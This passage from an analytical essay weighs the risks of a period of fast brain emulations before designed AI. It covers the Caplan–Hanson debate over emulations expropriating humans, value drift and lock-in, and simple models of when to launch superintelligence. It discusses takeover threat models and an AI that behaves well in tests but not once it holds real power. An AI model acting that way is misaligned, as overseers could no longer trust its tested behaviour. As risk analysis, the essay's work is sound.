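Other safety work depends on experiments. Researchers may want to know whether an AI that behaves well in tests will keep doing so when it has real power. If the AI learns its behaviour in training, they can't settle this by thought alone. They have to train systems and see how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the training. If each round takes a month and builds on the last, they can run twelve rounds in a year.

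The slowest work involves biological humans, who have to notice a problem, agree that it is serious and act on it. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that rapid AI progress in general would require the world to deal with problems much faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

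| Length of era | Thinking time at 1,000 times human speed | Month-long experiments, one after another | Three-year laws, one after another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | none | none |
| 1 month | 83 years | 1 | none |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 12 | none |
| 10 years | 10,000 years | 120 | 3 |

An era of a year or two would therefore give plenty of time for theory and adequate time for experiments, but too little for most new laws. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulations would be safer if they arrived early, while computers are still slow, because their effects would be more gradual. That would help mainly with the last column.

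Biological humans could also appoint emulations to act for them. A woman might let an emulation of herself manage her investments and cast her vote. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed and she checked on it once a month, it would be 83 years older each time they spoke. She could restart it from the original scan every month, but then it would have to relearn everything that had changed since the scan. It might be easier to settle the most important matters before the era starts. Forethought gives power-sharing agreements as an example of a solution that people shouldn't leave to a later superintelligence.

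How people use the time also matters. At the workshop that Wiley describes, Anders Sandberg said the worst case would be an AI that worked well until some turning point, after which nobody could avoid the danger. He wanted people to meet the dangers earlier, while AI was still manageable. A long era would help if emulations built weak designed AI, put it to work and learned from its failures. If they banned designed AI for ten years and then lifted the ban, they might have done ten thousand subjective years of theoretical work without gaining any practical experience.

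### Forty percent a year

Bryan Caplan used the same kind of multiplication as Salamon to argue that emulations would be dangerous. Hanson had called it a reasonable hope that biological humans would become the retirees of the new world. He wrote that today's workers don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because many workers have personal ties to pensioners. Emulations might spare humans for the same reasons.

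On Econlib, Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent.

Caplan didn't say how long a generation lasts. The chance that at least one of *n* generations does it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 40 percent after about 102 generations. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, 102 generations fit into a calendar year only if each lasts about ten subjective years.

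| Length of a generation in subjective years | Generations per human year | Chance of expropriation per human year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 39% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% |

Ten years is short, since human generations last roughly 25 years and Hanson expects emulations to have careers of about a century. Caplan may have assumed a higher speed, because "millennia" means at least 2,000 years. At 2,500 times human speed, a hundred generations of 25 years would pass in one calendar year.

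The 0.5 percent is only an example, and the formula assumes that each generation's risk is independent, when the risks could be closely linked. Suppose there is an even chance that the emulations' institutions protect human property permanently, and an even chance that they are weak, so that each generation has a 1 percent chance of seizing it. The first generation's risk is still 0.5 percent on average, but the total risk after a hundred generations is 32 percent instead of 39 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent, however long the era lasts. Getting through the first few months would then suggest a lower risk for the rest of the era.

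Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could. He said that a reasonable hope was very different from telling people not to worry, and that even if humans survived the year or two of the era, he could say little about what would happen to them afterwards. He didn't dispute the arithmetic or offer a different estimate.

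Caplan, again on Econlib, said his argument implied that biological humans would probably be wiped out one year into the era, and asked Hanson to explain what was wrong with it. That conclusion goes further than his calculation, because a 40 percent chance is less than even and people can lose their property without losing their lives. Still, humans who could no longer earn wages would be in serious trouble without their investments.

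Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks employers would copy people so docile that emulations would pose no serious threat even in the long run. He made his calculation as an objection to Hanson's picture, in which emulations behave much as people do now. But a docile workforce might still help its owner seize other people's property.

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security, which has little to do with generations. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from theft, but it is more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it. In that case, much of the danger could come at the beginning, when a successful theft could give a rival its first emulations.

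### Changing values

An era could also go badly without theft or violence. Over many subjective centuries, emulations might stop wanting what biological humans want. After four thousand years of work, Salamon's researchers might build an AI that did exactly what they intended, and biological humans might find those intentions appalling.

Competition could change emulations' values if, as Bostrom feared, leaner minds without human culture displaced the rest. According to *Economic consequences of AGI*, he thought only a single authority with firm control over the whole world could prevent this. Tallinn raised the possibility that an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Decisions about designed AI could then fall to very capable minds that were no longer quite human.

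How quickly values changed would depend partly on how people used saved copies. Salamon points out that an emulation could save itself at a moment of peak productivity and restart from that point whenever it began to feel different. If a company restarted its workers every subjective year, no worker would have more than a year to change. Laws, software and standing instructions would still accumulate, so the culture around the workers could change a great deal.

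Such restarts could also stop values from changing when they should. Whoever controlled the saved copies could use them to keep a workforce loyal indefinitely. 80,000 Hours warns that because digital people don't age or die, they could lock in one set of values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government. A longer era would give people more chances to set up such a system.

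Copying a person also doesn't guarantee good values at the start. Bostrom noted that human nature may be a poor template, and that an emulation might be accurate enough to do useful work but not to keep the original's values. An employer would quickly notice if a copied programmer couldn't program, but might take much longer to notice that she cared less about other people.

### An illustration of the best length

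A simple model with invented numbers gives an idea of how these gains and losses might balance. Suppose a catastrophe happens during the era at a constant rate of *λ* per year. Suppose also that the second transition has a risk of *p*·e^(−*kT*) after an era of *T* years. Here *p* is the risk if there is no era at all, and *k* measures how quickly safety work reduces it. The chance of getting through both the era and the transition is

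e^(−*λT*) × (1 − *p*·e^(−*kT*)).

This is highest when the remaining risk of the second transition has fallen to *λ*/(*k* + *λ*), which happens after

*T* = (1/*k*) · ln[*p*(*k* + *λ*)/*λ*]

years. If the formula gives a negative number, the best length is zero.

If *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 1, the second transition starts with a risk of 30 percent, which falls by 63 percent each year. This example uses 0.05 and 0.5 for *λ*, which are almost exactly the rates that Caplan's 0.5 percent per generation implies if generations last 100 or 10 subjective years, respectively.

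| Length of era | Total risk if *λ* = 0.05 | Total risk if *λ* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 3 months | 24% | 32% |
| 1 year | 15% | 46% |
| 1.8 years | 13% | 61% |
| 4 years | 19% | 87% |
| 10 years | 39% | 99% |

With the lower yearly risk, the best length is about 1.8 years, and anything from one to three years is nearly as good. The best length is zero with the higher risk. Two people who agree on every other number could still disagree about whether an emulation era would make the world safer, because one thinks generations are ten times longer than the other does. The similarity between 1.8 years and Hanson's "year or two" is a coincidence.

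Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used a model of the same form to ask when humanity should launch a superintelligent system. In one example, the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction. It is then best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

The speed of safety work affects the answer in a less obvious way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the other risks. The same pattern appears here, with *p* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.05:

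| Yearly fall in the risk of the second transition | Best length of era | Total risk at that length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (*k* = 0.1) | none | 30% |
| 18% (*k* = 0.2) | 2.0 years | 28% |
| 39% (*k* = 0.5) | 2.4 years | 19% |
| 63% (*k* = 1) | 1.8 years | 13% |
| Over 99.9% (*k* = 10) | 5 months | 3% |

In that paper Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, so he also counts ordinary deaths during the wait. He assumes people have forty years left on average, a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year. Adding this to *λ* reduces the best length from 1.8 years to about 1.5. The reduction would be smaller if emulated doctors quickly found ways to keep people alive.

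Running emulations faster makes the world safer only if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up the dangers. If they run ten times as fast and both *λ* and *k* rise tenfold as a result, the best era is a tenth as long on the calendar and the total risk is still 13 percent. Salamon's example meets the condition because her main danger, a rival country without emulations, advances at human speed, but Caplan's doesn't because his danger comes from the emulations themselves. Experiments make running faster less favorable, since they hold back safety work while the emulations' politics and values keep changing at full speed.

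The constant rates are also a simplification. Emulations would probably do the theoretical work first and then have to wait for experiments, so *k* would start high and fall. A long era would be less attractive if part of the danger never went away. If 10 of the original 30 percentage points are permanent, the best length is about 1.5 years and the total risk is 21 percent. But *λ* might be highest in the first months, when a theft or a coup could settle who controls emulations. Emulations that had survived those months would have more reason to wait. None of these figures includes *r*₁, the danger from the arrival of emulations, so even the 13 percent doesn't show that it is safer for emulations to come first.

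### Whether anyone can choose

In most forecasts, the era starts to end when the first laboratory builds a working designed AI, so extending the era would require every capable laboratory to delay building one. The formula instead assumes that the era's length can be chosen.

They may have good reasons not to. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and they face higher risks than humanity does, so they will accept a more dangerous launch. A company of emulations might expect competitors to put it out of business within months. If it faces a yearly risk of 0.5 while humanity's is 0.05, and *k* = 1, then by the formula the company should launch as soon as the launch risk falls to 33 percent, whereas the right level for humanity is under 5 percent.

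Binder concludes that publishing a partial solution to a safety problem can increase the total risk. Suppose a new technique cuts the launch risk from 50 to 30 percent. This would help if everyone were patient. But it also takes the risk below the company's limit, so the company may launch immediately, when it would otherwise have kept working on safety for some months.

If nobody controls when the era ends, its length is partly a matter of luck. Suppose designed AI has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, and the average wait is 1.8 years. In the example with *λ* = 0.05, the total risk is then about 19 percent, compared with 13 percent for an era that lasts exactly 1.8 years. More than two fifths of these eras end within a year, before safety work has had its full effect, and some last much too long.

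Salamon thought emulations might be better than humans at agreeing to wait. Copies of the same person would have fewer conflicts, potentially immortal minds might take a longer view, and those who had lived through the arrival of emulations might take the next upheaval more seriously. These hopes are reasonable if one group of copies dominates, but weaker if several groups compete, each made up of copies of a different person.

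A single group with a secure lead would have the most freedom to choose, including when to use its time. Bostrom's 2026 paper finds that in many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A six-month pause at that point would give emulations running at 1,000 times human speed 500 subjective years to study the system they were about to release, and enough time for about six experiments on it lasting a month each. Six months at the start of the era would give them as much time to think, but they would have to guess what kind of AI they were preparing for.
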